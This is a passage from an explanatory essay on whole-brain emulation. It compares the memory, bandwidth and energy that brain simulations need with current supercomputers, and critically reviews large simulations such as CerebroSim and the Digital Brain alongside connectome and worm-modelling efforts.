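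The two sets of figures probably assume different ways of updating synapses. At about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, a mouse brain has roughly 3,000 synapses per neuron. Updating all of them every 0.1 milliseconds takes at least 30 million operations per second for each neuron, but the lower estimate allows at most 4 million. The lower estimate must therefore assume event-driven simulation, in which a synapse is updated only when a spike arrives. The higher estimate works out at 70 to 140 million FLOP/s per neuron, enough for two to five operations per synapse at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues say elsewhere that event-driven methods cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude, which is consistent with this explanation. They also warn that the reduction is smaller in dense networks that spike a lot, and that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to adapt to these methods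 because their state changes continuously.

The difference matters even more for bandwidth. If a program updates every synapse at every step, each chip has to read its entire memory 10,000 times a second. For a full 288-gigabyte chip, that is nearly 3 petabytes per second, and no current chip comes close. At 10^14 synaptic events per second and seven bytes per event, an event-driven program needs only 0.7 petabytes per second for the whole brain, or about 160 gigabytes per second for each of 4,500 chips. A chip could easily reach that rate if the bytes lay in one continuous block, but they are scattered through its memory.

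The figure of seven bytes per synapse comes from Schöfmann and colleagues, who use four for the synapse's weight, one for its delay and two for the identity of the receiving neuron. Their figure provides an independent check on the memory estimate. A brain with 10^14 synapses would need 0.7 petabytes, and one with 10^15 would need 7. The number of synapses in a human brain is uncertain enough that we can't tell whether the model would fit in El Capitan's memory.

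More detailed models need more memory. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion piece for general readers, says a single neuron can easily have 50,000 free parameters. At four bytes each, the parameters for a whole human brain would take 17 petabytes, about three times El Capitan's memory. Sandberg and Bostrom put the storage needed at between 5 × 10^15 and about 10^28 bits. El Capitan's memory exceeds the low end of that range by less than a factor of ten.

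Two techniques can reduce the memory needed. Schöfmann and colleagues found that 16-bit weights, which save two bytes per synapse, gave statistically correct activity in their network. A program can also avoid storing connections by regenerating them from a random seed whenever it needs them. This works for a network whose connections are random and never change. It would not help much with emulating a particular brain, because what that brain has learned is in its individual weights, which no random seed would reproduce.

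### One chip, one server, one supercomputer

One chip can hold a model of an insect's brain, but not a mouse's. At 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, a fruit fly's roughly 140,000 neurons need 2 to 4 gigabytes, and Schons says a modern laptop can comfortably run a model of this size. A mouse's 70 million neurons need 1 to 2 terabytes. A Blackwell Ultra chip can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain fast enough, but can store only about a seventh to a quarter of the model. A model of the human brain would need thousands of times more memory than the chip has.

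A server with eight of these chips would have 2.3 terabytes, just enough for the mouse brain by the same estimate. A human brain would need between 560 and 1,120 such servers. Someone could keep the synapse data on cheaper, slower storage and load it as needed, but then the processors would wait even longer for data and the model would run far more slowly than a brain.

A supercomputer has enough memory for the simplified model. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes are at least twice what the mouse-based estimate requires, and it has several times the FLOP/s that an event-driven program would need. If the program updates every synapse at every step, El Capitan is about six times too slow to run in real time, and LineShine is between four and five times too slow. The two largest AI data centres, with their 2.1 million H100 equivalents, would have about 200 times the higher estimate of 10^19 FLOP/s if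 they could use all their computing power.

In practice, Schons reports, a human-scale model on 14,012 graphics chips took about ten hours to simulate five minutes, 120 times slower than real time, because the links between the chips could not move data fast enough. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that AI companies have spent a decade learning to spread one program efficiently over many chips, while neuroscientists have only recently begun. Inefficient software may therefore explain some of the slowdown.

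Sandberg and Bostrom's definition doesn't require an emulation to run at the brain's speed, so a slow one still counts. But a model that runs 120 times slower than the brain could not hold a conversation or control a robot. It would also be nearly useless for studying learning, because one simulated day would take four months.

Whether a supercomputer has room for an emulation depends on how strict the standard is. In their online summary, Zanichelli and colleagues require at least approximately all of the neurons, an accurate map of their synapses, a variety of cell types, neuron models at least as detailed as point neurons, and a time resolution fine enough for spikes. By the mouse-based estimate, such a model would fit in El Capitan, though nobody has the synapse map. Schons says a biologically faithful emulation also needs connections that can grow and disappear, and interacting neuromodulator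 systems. The hardware estimates leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulation and glia, so a model of that size could not form a new memory, and a faithful one would need more room. Hardware limits alone therefore support the sceptic's claim only if an emulation must include much of this extra detail or run as fast as the brain.

### Keeping the memory beside the processor

In an ordinary computer the memory and the processor are separate, and every synaptic weight has to travel between them. Neuromorphic chips, which are modeled on networks of neurons, reduce this traffic. They store the synapses next to the circuits that use them, have dedicated hardware for routing spikes, and often do work only when a spike arrives.

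IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024 for Sandia National Laboratories in the US, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is more than 1% of a human brain's neurons but only about 0.1% of its synapses, even at a low estimate of 100 trillion. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron, whereas a brain has at least 1,000, so comparing neurons alone overstates the machine's scale about tenfold.

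These systems are also restrictive. TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi chips limit the precision of the weights, the delays between neurons and the kinds of neuron a modeller can use. BrainScaleS-2, which represents neurons with analog circuits, allows 256 synapses per neuron circuit. SpiNNaker, a machine made of many small processors of the type used in mobile phones, was built for simulation steps of one millisecond. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it at first ran one network 20 times slower than real time. Other researchers later got it to run that network in real time by redistributing the work for that specific model.

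The network is a standard test for this kind of hardware. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Its statistics come from rats and cats, but the individual connections are random. Senk et al. (2026) use it to compare the speed and energy use of different machines. They measure speed by the real-time factor, which is the computing time divided by the brain time simulated. They measure energy per synaptic event, which is one spike reaching one synapse.

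Schöfmann and colleagues set the speed record on this test with four Graphcore IPUs, which are commercial AI chips. Each IPU has 1,472 cores, and each core has 624 kibibytes of its own memory. A core can read any part of that memory in six clock cycles, which avoids the delay of fetching data from distant memory. The cores still have to exchange spikes, so the researchers arranged them in a grid where each core stores only the synapses from one group of neurons to another and receives spikes only from the first group. The network ran 22.7 times faster than real time. The previous record was about 20 times, set on neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 boards that use chips with reconfigurable circuits.

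When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of IPUs to eight, the speed fell to at most 15.6 times real time. The network already fitted on four chips, and spreading it over eight meant spikes had further to travel. Even in the fastest run, delivering spikes to synapses took the most time and updating the neurons took the least.

Larger models are hard to fit on the four chips, which have less than 4 gigabytes of memory between them. The next standard test networks have at least ten times as many neurons. On-chip memory makes a small network very fast, but it is poorly suited to storing a petabyte. At the same number of synapses per chip, a human brain would need about 1.3 million IPUs.

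### The power bill

Schöfmann and colleagues collected published results on this network, and these can be compared with the brain's 20 watts. The last column gives the energy per event multiplied by 10^14 events per second, a mid-range figure for a human brain based on Carlsmith's spike rates.

| Hardware | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) | Power at 10^14 events per second |
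|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Intel server processors | 2.46 | 9.94 | 994 megawatts |
| SpiNNaker | 1.00 | 0.601 | 60 megawatts |
| 4 AMD server processors | 0.53 | 0.48 | 48 megawatts |
| One RTX 4090 graphics chip | 0.27 | 0.074 | 7.4 megawatts |
| neuroAIx | 0.05 | 0.048 | 4.8 megawatts |
| 4 Graphcore IPUs | 0.044 | 0.013 | 1.3 megawatts |
| Human brain | 1 | 0.0000002 | 20 watts |

On these figures, the IPUs use about 65,000 times as much energy per event as the brain. The comparison is rough because the IPU measurement covers only the chips, the neuroAIx measurement includes memory and other parts on the boards, and the brain's 20 watts also keep its cells alive. The last column favors the machines because it assumes that a million chips could exchange spikes with as little energy per spike as four, and that they would use no power while idle. In the test, the four IPUs together drew about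 290 watts. If 1.3 million IPUs each drew power at the same rate, the total would be about 95 megawatts, more than twice what LineShine uses.

The gap is just as clear on small machines. The RTX 4090's figures imply that it drew about 260 watts, as much as 13 human brains, to run a network about a millionth the size of one brain, though it ran nearly four times faster than real time. This power demand doesn't rule out emulation, because a power station can supply megawatts. Efficiency has also improved quickly, with the energy per event falling more than 700-fold between the first and last rows of machines.

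### When the hardware might catch up

The memory of leading supercomputers grew about 540-fold in the 20 years between the Earth Simulator and El Capitan. If the memory on one chip grew as fast from 288 gigabytes, it could hold the simplified human model by roughly the early 2050s, and an eight-chip server could do so in the second half of the 2040s. These dates are more likely to be too early than too late, because the growth in supercomputer memory came partly from bigger budgets and more chips.

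Interconnect bandwidth is improving more slowly, by 1.4-fold every two years. The human-scale run was 120 times slower than real time, and at that rate bandwidth would take about 28 years to grow 120-fold. Better programs could shorten that time a great deal, and event-driven methods are the obvious candidates. Zanichelli and colleagues think that, with enough research, real-time emulation of a human brain may be feasible "in the not-too-distant future", probably on large clusters at first.

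The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is likely a few decades away. One of the institute's scientists, Anton Arkhipov, helped write the work by Zanichelli and colleagues that the article describes, so the forecast is not independent. It is also about more than computers, because even a machine with enough memory would need measurements of a real brain.

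## What the largest brain-sized simulations did

Several teams have built networks with as many neurons as a human brain or a large part of one. They had no complete measurements of a real brain, so they filled the gaps with averages and random numbers. The most publicized figure is usually the number of neurons, which is a poor guide to what a network contains or what anyone can learn from it. Scientists were already arguing about this in 2009.

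### Earlier attempts

In November 2009, IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, run on a Blue Gene supercomputer with 147,456 processors. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) gives its size as about one billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. One billion is 1.2% of the 86 billion neurons in the whole human brain. The 4.5% in the title is correct only if the human total is about 22 billion, which is much closer to the number in the cortex than in the whole brain.

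Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL in Lausanne, attacked the announcement in a letter to IBM's chief technology officer. IBM had used point neurons, and he thought that a billion of them were nothing like a cat's brain. His own Blue Brain project simulated far fewer neurons in much more detail. It also used an IBM machine, and *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) describes it as four black boxes the size of refrigerators. The machine's 2,000 chips performed 22.8 trillion operations a second, and the project used them to simulate part of a neocortical column, a small block of a rat's cortex. The project's ultimate goal was to simulate a mouse brain, according to an interview reposted on Alterozoom.

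Markram's public forecasts went further. An article by Markram (2012) came with the prediction that by 2020 digital brains might represent the inner workings of a single brain cell, or even of the whole brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. In January 2013 the European Commission selected his Human Brain Project for about a billion euros in funding. According to National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?*, the idea caused an uproar among neuroscientists, and the size of the budget made it worse. Slashdot's *Why We Should Build a Supercomputer Replica of the Human Brain* quotes a Wired article in which Markram blames a lack of ambition for the failure to understand the brain.

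One of his reasons for the project was close to the sceptical view of computing power. In Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, he argued that computers still could not do many things that animals do effortlessly, even though processors kept getting faster. Programs had become much better at recognising objects, for example, but made poor use of a scene's context. He hoped engineers would learn how to do better from a simulated brain.

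He did not expect the simulated brain to see or act as soon as it was finished. He told Live Science in *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain* that someone would first have to teach it to sense, act and make decisions, using virtual agents in virtual worlds. Even on a machine performing 10^18 operations per second, it would learn slower than real time.

The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. Tangermann writes in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that it "fell largely flat", which is fair if the project is judged against Markram's promise. But it helped pay for software that researchers still use, including the program for graphics chips that Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*.

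In 2013, Markus Diesmann, a neurophysicist at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, and his team simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer. Each second of brain activity took 40 minutes to simulate, a real-time factor of 2,400. RIKEN (2013), the institute that housed the K computer, said the run was a test of NEST, a free program that any neuroscientist can use. The team had connected the neurons at random and did not expect to learn anything new about the brain. For years afterwards, NEST could handle only about 1% of the brain's neurons, a limit that TOP500's *Software Breakthrough Paves the Way for Full Brain Simulations on Exascale Supercomputers* attributes mostly to computer memory.

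### Six questions

IBM and Markram were really arguing about how much detail a neuron needs before a network of them deserves the name of a brain. A reader who sees an announcement of a "human brain simulation" can ask about that and five other things:

- How does the program model each neuron? The choice is usually between point neurons and detailed neurons, which have many compartments.
- Where does the wiring come from? A team can use a map of individual synapses, which nobody has for a human brain, or measurements of how strongly whole regions connect, or a random-number generator.
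- Do the synapses change while the program runs? If they don't, the network cannot learn or form a lasting memory.
- What are the input and the output? A network that receives only random noise and controls nothing cannot see or act, however large it is.
- How fast does it run? The real-time factor is the useful number here, and a team can only give one if it also states how much brain time it simulated.
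- What did the team check it against? Agreement with another program is evidence that the code works. Agreement with recordings from a real brain is evidence about the brain, especially if nobody used those recordings to build the model.

### Four recent simulations

In 2024 a Chinese team led by Wenlian Lu published *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, which described the Digital Brain, a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. A year later, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a mouse's cortex on Fugaku with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. Golosio and colleagues, mostly at Jülich and the University of Cagliari in Italy, released their work in December 2025. In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues described a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on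 LineShine in *CerebroSim*.

| | Digital Brain | Mouse cortex | Jülich and Cagliari | CerebroSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in largest run | 86 billion | 9 million | 230 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses in largest run | 47.8 trillion | 26 billion | 2.59 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Neuron model | Point neurons | Detailed neurons | Point neurons | Point neurons |
| Source of wiring | Brain scans | Allen Institute data on cell types and connections | Random | Brain scans between small regions, random between cells |
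| Changing synapses | None stored one by one | Unclear | No | No |
| Input and output | Input for a visual task | Cortex only, no body | No senses or body | Random background spikes, no senses or body |
| Speed | 120 times slower than a brain | An estimated 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s | About 15 times slower than a brain, for a smaller model | 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s, brain time not given |
| Checked against | Brain scans | Announced as a technical milestone | The team's earlier program | Mismatch with brain scans |

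The simulations with the most neurons have the fewest synapses per neuron. The Digital Brain has about 560 and CerebroSim about 1,160, compared with 2,900 in the mouse cortex and 11,250 in the Jülich network. Estimates for a human brain range from about 1,000 to 10,000. So the Digital Brain has about as many neurons as a human brain but at most about half as many synapses, and perhaps only a twentieth.

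Of the four simulations, the Digital Brain did best at taking input and at being checked against a real brain. Lu's team reported that the model reproduced the blood-oxygen signals in scans of a resting human brain, and that it responded to input in a visual task. But "assimilation" in the paper's title means adjusting a model until its output follows the measurements, so a close match is much less impressive than it would be without that fitting. Golosio and colleagues also point out that the Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses, so it could not hold a memory that depended on the strength of particular ones.

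The simulated mouse cortex has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the Digital Brain, but it needed 145,728 of Fugaku's computers because it models each neuron in such detail. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*, it covers 86 connected regions and could be used to study how seizures spread or how damage from Alzheimer's disease moves through a network. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it at the Allen Institute, was more modest than the headline, calling it a technical milestone that gave the team confidence in building much larger models.

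### An estimate that became a result

The Jülich and Cagliari work is mainly about how to build a large network quickly in the memory of many graphics chips. In one test, Golosio and colleagues used a model of 32 areas of a macaque monkey's cortex involved in vision. Each area is a patch of one square millimetre, and data from tracing real nerve fibres determine how the areas connect. The new method cut the setup time from 686 seconds to about 56. It made little difference to the simulation itself, which still ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 chips.

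The team then compared the new program's output with that of their previous version, measuring how often the neurons fired, how regular the gaps between spikes were, and how closely pairs of neurons fired together. The two versions differed no more than repeated runs of the old one did. The old version had already passed a comparison with the ordinary NEST program. These checks are good evidence that the new code does what the team intended, but they don't test the simulation against a monkey's brain.

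For larger sizes, the team switched to a random network in which every neuron has 11,250 inputs. The biggest run used 1,024 chips of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, and covered one second of brain time after half a second of warm-up. The computing centre's rules prevented larger runs, so the team estimated the requirements for bigger networks. Each chip builds its share of the network independently, so four chips can build four shares of a huge network without the other shares being built. This gives the memory and set-up time that the full network would need, but it doesn't simulate any spikes.

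By this method, all of Leonardo could hold 3.5 × 10^13 connections, which Golosio and colleagues put at about 10% of the human cortex. They expected that JUPITER, Jülich's newer machine, could hold 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 connections, because its chips have more memory and it has nearly twice as many computers. That network would have 87 times as many neurons as the largest one they ran. If 3.5 × 10^13 connections are a tenth of the cortex, 10^14 are less than a third of it, so the estimate supports at most the claim that the network would be of "the same order of magnitude" as a human cortex.

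Tangermann wrote that the team had demonstrated a network on JUPITER that matched the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, but the paper only estimated that one would fit. Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* (2026) kept to the Leonardo estimate and noted that it assumes random connections. It also concluded that simulating an entire human brain was still far beyond what was possible. By then, February 2026, the Digital Brain had already reached 86 billion neurons, so the conclusion is right only if "simulation" means more than matching the brain's size.

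### How CerebroSim builds its network

Feng and colleagues work at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, and one of them, Yutong Lu, is LineShine's chief designer. They start with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, which divide the brain into small blocks called voxels. The model divides about 16 billion neurons among 18,432 voxels in the cortex, and about 70 billion among 1,536 voxels in the rest of the brain. Within each group, a voxel gets neurons in proportion to its volume of grey matter in the scan. Cortical voxels average about 870,000 neurons each, and the others about 46 million. The model is therefore coarsest outside the cortex, where most of the neurons are, including those in the cerebellum.

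The wiring between voxels comes from diffusion-weighted imaging, a type of MRI that measures how water moves through tissue and so picks up the direction of large bundles of nerve fibres. This gives a strength C(i, j) for the connection from voxel i to voxel j. The program divides each strength by the total for that voxel:

p(i → j) = C(i, j) / Σₖ C(i, k)

The result is the probability that a connection leaving voxel i ends in voxel j. For example, if a voxel's strengths to three others were 6, 3 and 1, about 60%, 30% and 10% of its connections would go to them. The scans don't show which cell connects to which, so the simulation uses a random-number generator to assign those connections.

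The 19,968 voxels make about 400 million pairs, and the model has 100 trillion synapses. If the synapses were spread evenly over the pairs, each number from the scan would represent about 250,000 synapses.

Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models that produces spikes. In its standard form, the voltage V follows one equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I(t)

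Here I(t) is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage V leaks back to its resting value V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and its voltage resets. In CerebroSim, each neuron also receives random spikes that represent background activity.

The strength and delay of each synapse come from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and never change during a run. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. This is a sensible reason, but without plasticity the simulation can't learn.

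### Saving memory and combining messages

CerebroSim's synapses are random and fixed, so the program can regenerate them from a seed instead of storing them. It computes the seed from the spiking neuron's identity and a few other numbers. The team tested this on 144 of LineShine's computers, or nodes, with a model of 0.78% of the brain's regions. A more compact index of the synapses cut memory use to 65% of the usual amount, and regenerating the synapses cut it to 21.8%. Feng and colleagues don't state whether the full-sized run used regeneration. If it did, the program held each of the 100 trillion synapses in memory only while processing a spike that used it.

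A more basic problem was that the messages carrying spikes were very small. In the full-sized run, each of the program's nearly 300,000 processes had to send messages to about 19,000 others, and the average message was 357 bytes. LineShine's network links need packets of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to work at full speed. The team calculated that 357-byte messages would use only about 4.4% of a link's capacity.

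Feng and colleagues got around this by combining messages. Each process groups spikes going the same way and sends them to an intermediate process, which keeps what it needs, regroups the rest and passes them on. This takes longer for any one spike, but most can wait because the average delay in the model is about 76 time steps. Only the spikes due in the next exchange are urgent, so the others travel in the background while the processors do other work. The whole program ran between 59% and 262% faster than it did with standard methods for sending data to every process.

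### One per cent of the machine

The full-sized run sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 18,432 nodes, each of which has a theoretical peak of 120.6 × 10^12:

18,432 × 120.6 × 10^12 ≈ 2,220 × 10^15 FLOP/s

24.44 ÷ 2,220 ≈ 1.1%

Maruccia (2026), in *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*, reports that LineShine reaches about 80% of its peak on the test that decides the TOP500 ranking. The test involves solving a very large set of linear equations, which lets a processor do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. Delivering spikes, by contrast, takes a lot of fetching and very little arithmetic.

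The paper's abstract gives two much higher percentages, which measure how efficiently CerebroSim scales to more nodes, not how much of each processor's peak speed it uses. The 91% is for weak scaling, in which the network grows along with the number of nodes. The program ran at 0.21 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 144 nodes, and 128 times as many nodes gave about 91% of 128 times that speed. But those 144 nodes were using only 1.2% of their peak. The 94% is for strong scaling, in which the network stays the same size. Going from 4,608 nodes to 18,432 made the whole-brain model run about 3.8 times as fast, out of a possible four. Both percentages are impressive for a program that sends so many tiny messages.

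On this kind of program, the best machine in the world delivered about 1.1% of its rated speed, so comparing an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s with a supercomputer's rating can be misleading. A program that did the brain's job in a different way might use much more of the rated speed, as the matrix arithmetic in today's AI systems generally does. The problem is therefore worse for emulating the brain than for matching human performance.

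The computation ran at 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s and took about 2,900 seconds, or 48 minutes, but Feng and colleagues do not say how much brain activity they simulated. If they simulated ten seconds, the machine ran about 290 times slower than a brain, and if they simulated five minutes, about ten times slower. A speed record for brain simulation should include the simulated time, because without it there's no way to tell whether CerebroSim is faster than the Digital Brain.

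### What CerebroSim was compared with

Feng and colleagues set up the model in two conditions, one normal and one meant to resemble epilepsy. They show the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, from four voxels in the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. In the normal condition, the neurons fire steadily and independently. In the epileptic condition, the excitatory neurons fire in irregular clusters, and the inhibitory neurons follow them less closely.

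A neuroscientist would hope to see these patterns, but the team only compared two versions of the same model by eye. They did not compare the spikes with recordings from people with or without epilepsy. A network of a few thousand integrate-and-fire neurons can produce both steady and clustered firing if someone adjusts the balance of excitation and inhibition, so the results are not yet evidence that the rest of the 86 billion neurons contributed anything.

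Feng and colleagues also mention an apparent mismatch between the model's output and functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. They call this "a promising direction rather than a barrier". They may be right, since blood oxygen changes much more slowly than neurons fire, and a better model of how the two are related might remove the discrepancy. But the simulated activity might also be wrong, so the largest brain-sized simulation has not yet passed a test against a real brain.

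### The size of a brain

Thomas Nowotny, who works on brain simulation at the University of Sussex, told New Scientist, in remarks quoted by Tangermann, that researchers may be able to make brain-sized simulations, but "we can't make simulations of the brain". CerebroSim illustrates the difference. Changing its random seed would produce a network with 100 trillion different synapses that would be just as good by the team's own standards. A real brain's synapses are not interchangeable in this way, because they hold what it has learned.

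CerebroSim also falls short of Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation. It has the neurons and the time resolution for spikes, but lacks an accurate map of the synapses.

Diesmann still thinks size is worth having, and told New Scientist that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones". One good reason to expect this in a model of the cortex is that neurons with shared inputs tend to fire together, so a small network can show synchronised activity that exists only because it is small. Golosio and colleagues give every neuron 11,250 inputs. In a random network of 225,000 neurons, the number they put on one chip, any two neurons share about 5% of their inputs, while in a network of 20 billion they share almost none. A researcher who wants realistic numbers of inputs without this side effect therefore needs a large network.

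It is unclear whether random networks do anything new at the size of a cortex. The average firing rate in the Jülich network did not depend on its size. Artificial networks, such as the ones behind chatbots, improved with size because their builders also trained them on more examples. If Diesmann has those networks in mind, the comparison is weak, because the Jülich network and CerebroSim have fixed synapses and have learned nothing.

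Feng and colleagues want to use CerebroSim to study how epilepsy and neurodegenerative diseases work, and eventually to predict the effects of drugs. These uses don't require an emulation. A brain model might predict how a seizure spreads using only the links between regions, just as a weather model is useful without tracking every molecule of air. The team could test this by building the model from one patient's scans, predicting where that patient's seizures begin, and comparing the predictions with electrode recordings. The same test would also be worth running on a model with a thousandth as many neurons. If the small model did as well, there would be little reason to use 18,432 nodes.

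## What must be known about a brain first

CerebroSim's synapses are random because nobody has a map of the real ones. Even with a perfect map, its builders would lack much of what an emulation needs, which is information of three kinds:

- Wiring: which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. A map of this is a connectome.
- Activity: what the neurons do while the animal is alive and behaving.
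- Rules: how each neuron responds to its inputs, and how its synapses change with experience.

Researchers map the wiring in dead brains and record activity in living ones. They can rarely observe the rules directly, so they choose equations for the neurons and adjust the unknown numbers until the model's activity resembles the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that researchers can also use recordings to test the finished model on activity they did not use to build it.

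### Maps of the wiring

To make a connectome, researchers usually preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the pictures and follows each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading.

The first connectome appeared in 1986 and covered *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 300 neurons. Researchers spent 15 years tracing neurons by hand with coloured pens, and they combined parts of five animals. Researchers now have about ten connectomes from individual worms, as well as complete maps of the adult fruit fly's brain. According to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*, the largest map so far covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million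 connections.

Researchers have mapped only samples of mammalian brains. The largest from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest from a human is also about a cubic millimetre, taken from the temporal cortex. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully proofread 104 of them.

Zanichelli and colleagues give the human sample's share of the brain as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. A human brain has a volume of about 1.3 litres, or 1.3 million cubic millimetres:

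1 ÷ 1,300,000 ≈ 0.0000008 = 0.00008%

The first figure is therefore about right, and the second is almost 80 times too small. Someone may have worked out the share as a fraction, about 0.000001, and then added a percent sign.

Pictures of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes if each point in the image were a cube 10 nanometres wide. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. The simplified model of a human brain needs only 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, so the raw pictures are about a million times larger than the model built from them. The best compression methods shrink such pictures up to 128-fold, which would still leave at least 16 exabytes, or 16 million terabytes. A mouse brain would need about one exabyte before compression.

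### Recordings of the activity

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. Both use calcium imaging, in which researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. The glow changes slowly, and the microscopes usually take only 1 to 30 pictures a second, so the method misses individual spikes in many kinds of neuron.

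In one of the larger worm studies, Atanas and colleagues filmed about 60 freely moving animals for 16 minutes each, recording around 150 neurons in the head at 1.7 pictures a second. In mice, calcium imaging reaches about a million neurons in the cortex, or 1.4% of the brain's total. Electrodes can time each spike to the millisecond, but they pick up a few thousand neurons at most. Human recordings at this level of detail come only from patients in clinical settings and cover very small patches of brain.

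Zanichelli and colleagues expect mapping large brains to become feasible long before recording their activity does. Anatomists can spend years slicing and photographing preserved tissue, but physiologists have to keep an animal alive and usually hold its head still. The team proposes studying small animals in which researchers can measure everything, to learn how to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. Researchers could then apply those predictions to a mouse or human connectome. The worm may be a poor place to start, since only a few of its neurons are thought to spike.

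Data on both wiring and activity from the same brain are very rare. The best-known example is the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in which the MICrONS project recorded the neurons before slicing the tissue. On an Allen Institute podcast, a scientist recalls reading that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons, when the project had just finished almost exactly that experiment.

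### What a perfect map leaves out

An electron microscope shows the shapes of neurons in great detail but gives only limited evidence of which chemical a synapse releases, which receptors detect it, or which ion channels are in the membrane. These molecules determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron, how strongly it does so, and how easily a neuron fires. Two synapses that look the same in a connectome may therefore have quite different effects.

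Randi and colleagues tested how well wiring predicts activity in the worm. They used light to activate neurons one at a time while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the connectome suggested. One reason is that neuropeptides carry signals between neurons that no synapse connects. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 pairings between them and their receptors. Carlsmith could still be right that such signals add little to the amount of arithmetic, but a model without them can make wrong predictions.

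Recording more activity does not determine the rules either, because many combinations of synaptic strengths and neuron properties can produce the same recording. A model may match the recording with the wrong combination and fail when conditions change. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by interfering with the activity, as Randi and colleagues did. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed doing this for every neuron in the worm to work out how each one turns inputs into outputs. They expected the experiments to take thousands of hours.

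A connectome also describes only one animal at a single moment. It shows where the synapses were when the animal died, but not how they would have changed if it had lived. Even between worms of the same age and sex, 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ, although mostly the same neurons touch each other. Nobody knows how many of those differences matter for behaviour.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

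Schons gives the sceptics' objection in its bluntest form: researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, and there is still no convincing digital worm. This is a good objection because a lack of computing power can't explain the failure, since an ordinary home computer can run a model of the worm's 300 neurons.

The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011. Its programmers combined the connectome with models of ion channels, muscles and the worm's body. They lacked electrical measurements for most of the channels, so they borrowed values from related channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but matching the animal's other behaviour, such as finding food by smell or learning to avoid a harmful chemical, remains a goal. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the nervous system sent signals to the body but did not yet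 receive sensory signals from it.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, connects a simulated worm's brain, body and surroundings in a closed loop. It has 136 neurons, each modelled as many compartments, and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm senses a chemical in its surroundings and zigzags towards it, much as a real one does. When the team removed the synapses or the neurons' branches, the worm moved forward poorly, which suggests that the network contributed to its movement.

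Zhao and colleagues compared only five of BAAIWorm's model neurons with electrical recordings from real cells. For the others, they used values from neurons with similar functions. They searched for synapse strengths that made the whole network's activity resemble calcium recordings. The match was close, but the team had fitted the model to produce it, as with the Digital Brain. BAAIWorm still includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and produces only one main behaviour, and no worm model yet includes neuropeptides.

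Simeon and colleagues took the opposite approach and left out the biology. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict each neuron's next level of activity from earlier levels. The best networks stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. The results suggest that extending this to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A network like this would still be a simulation of the worm rather than an emulation, however accurate its predictions became.

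### A fly brain without a body

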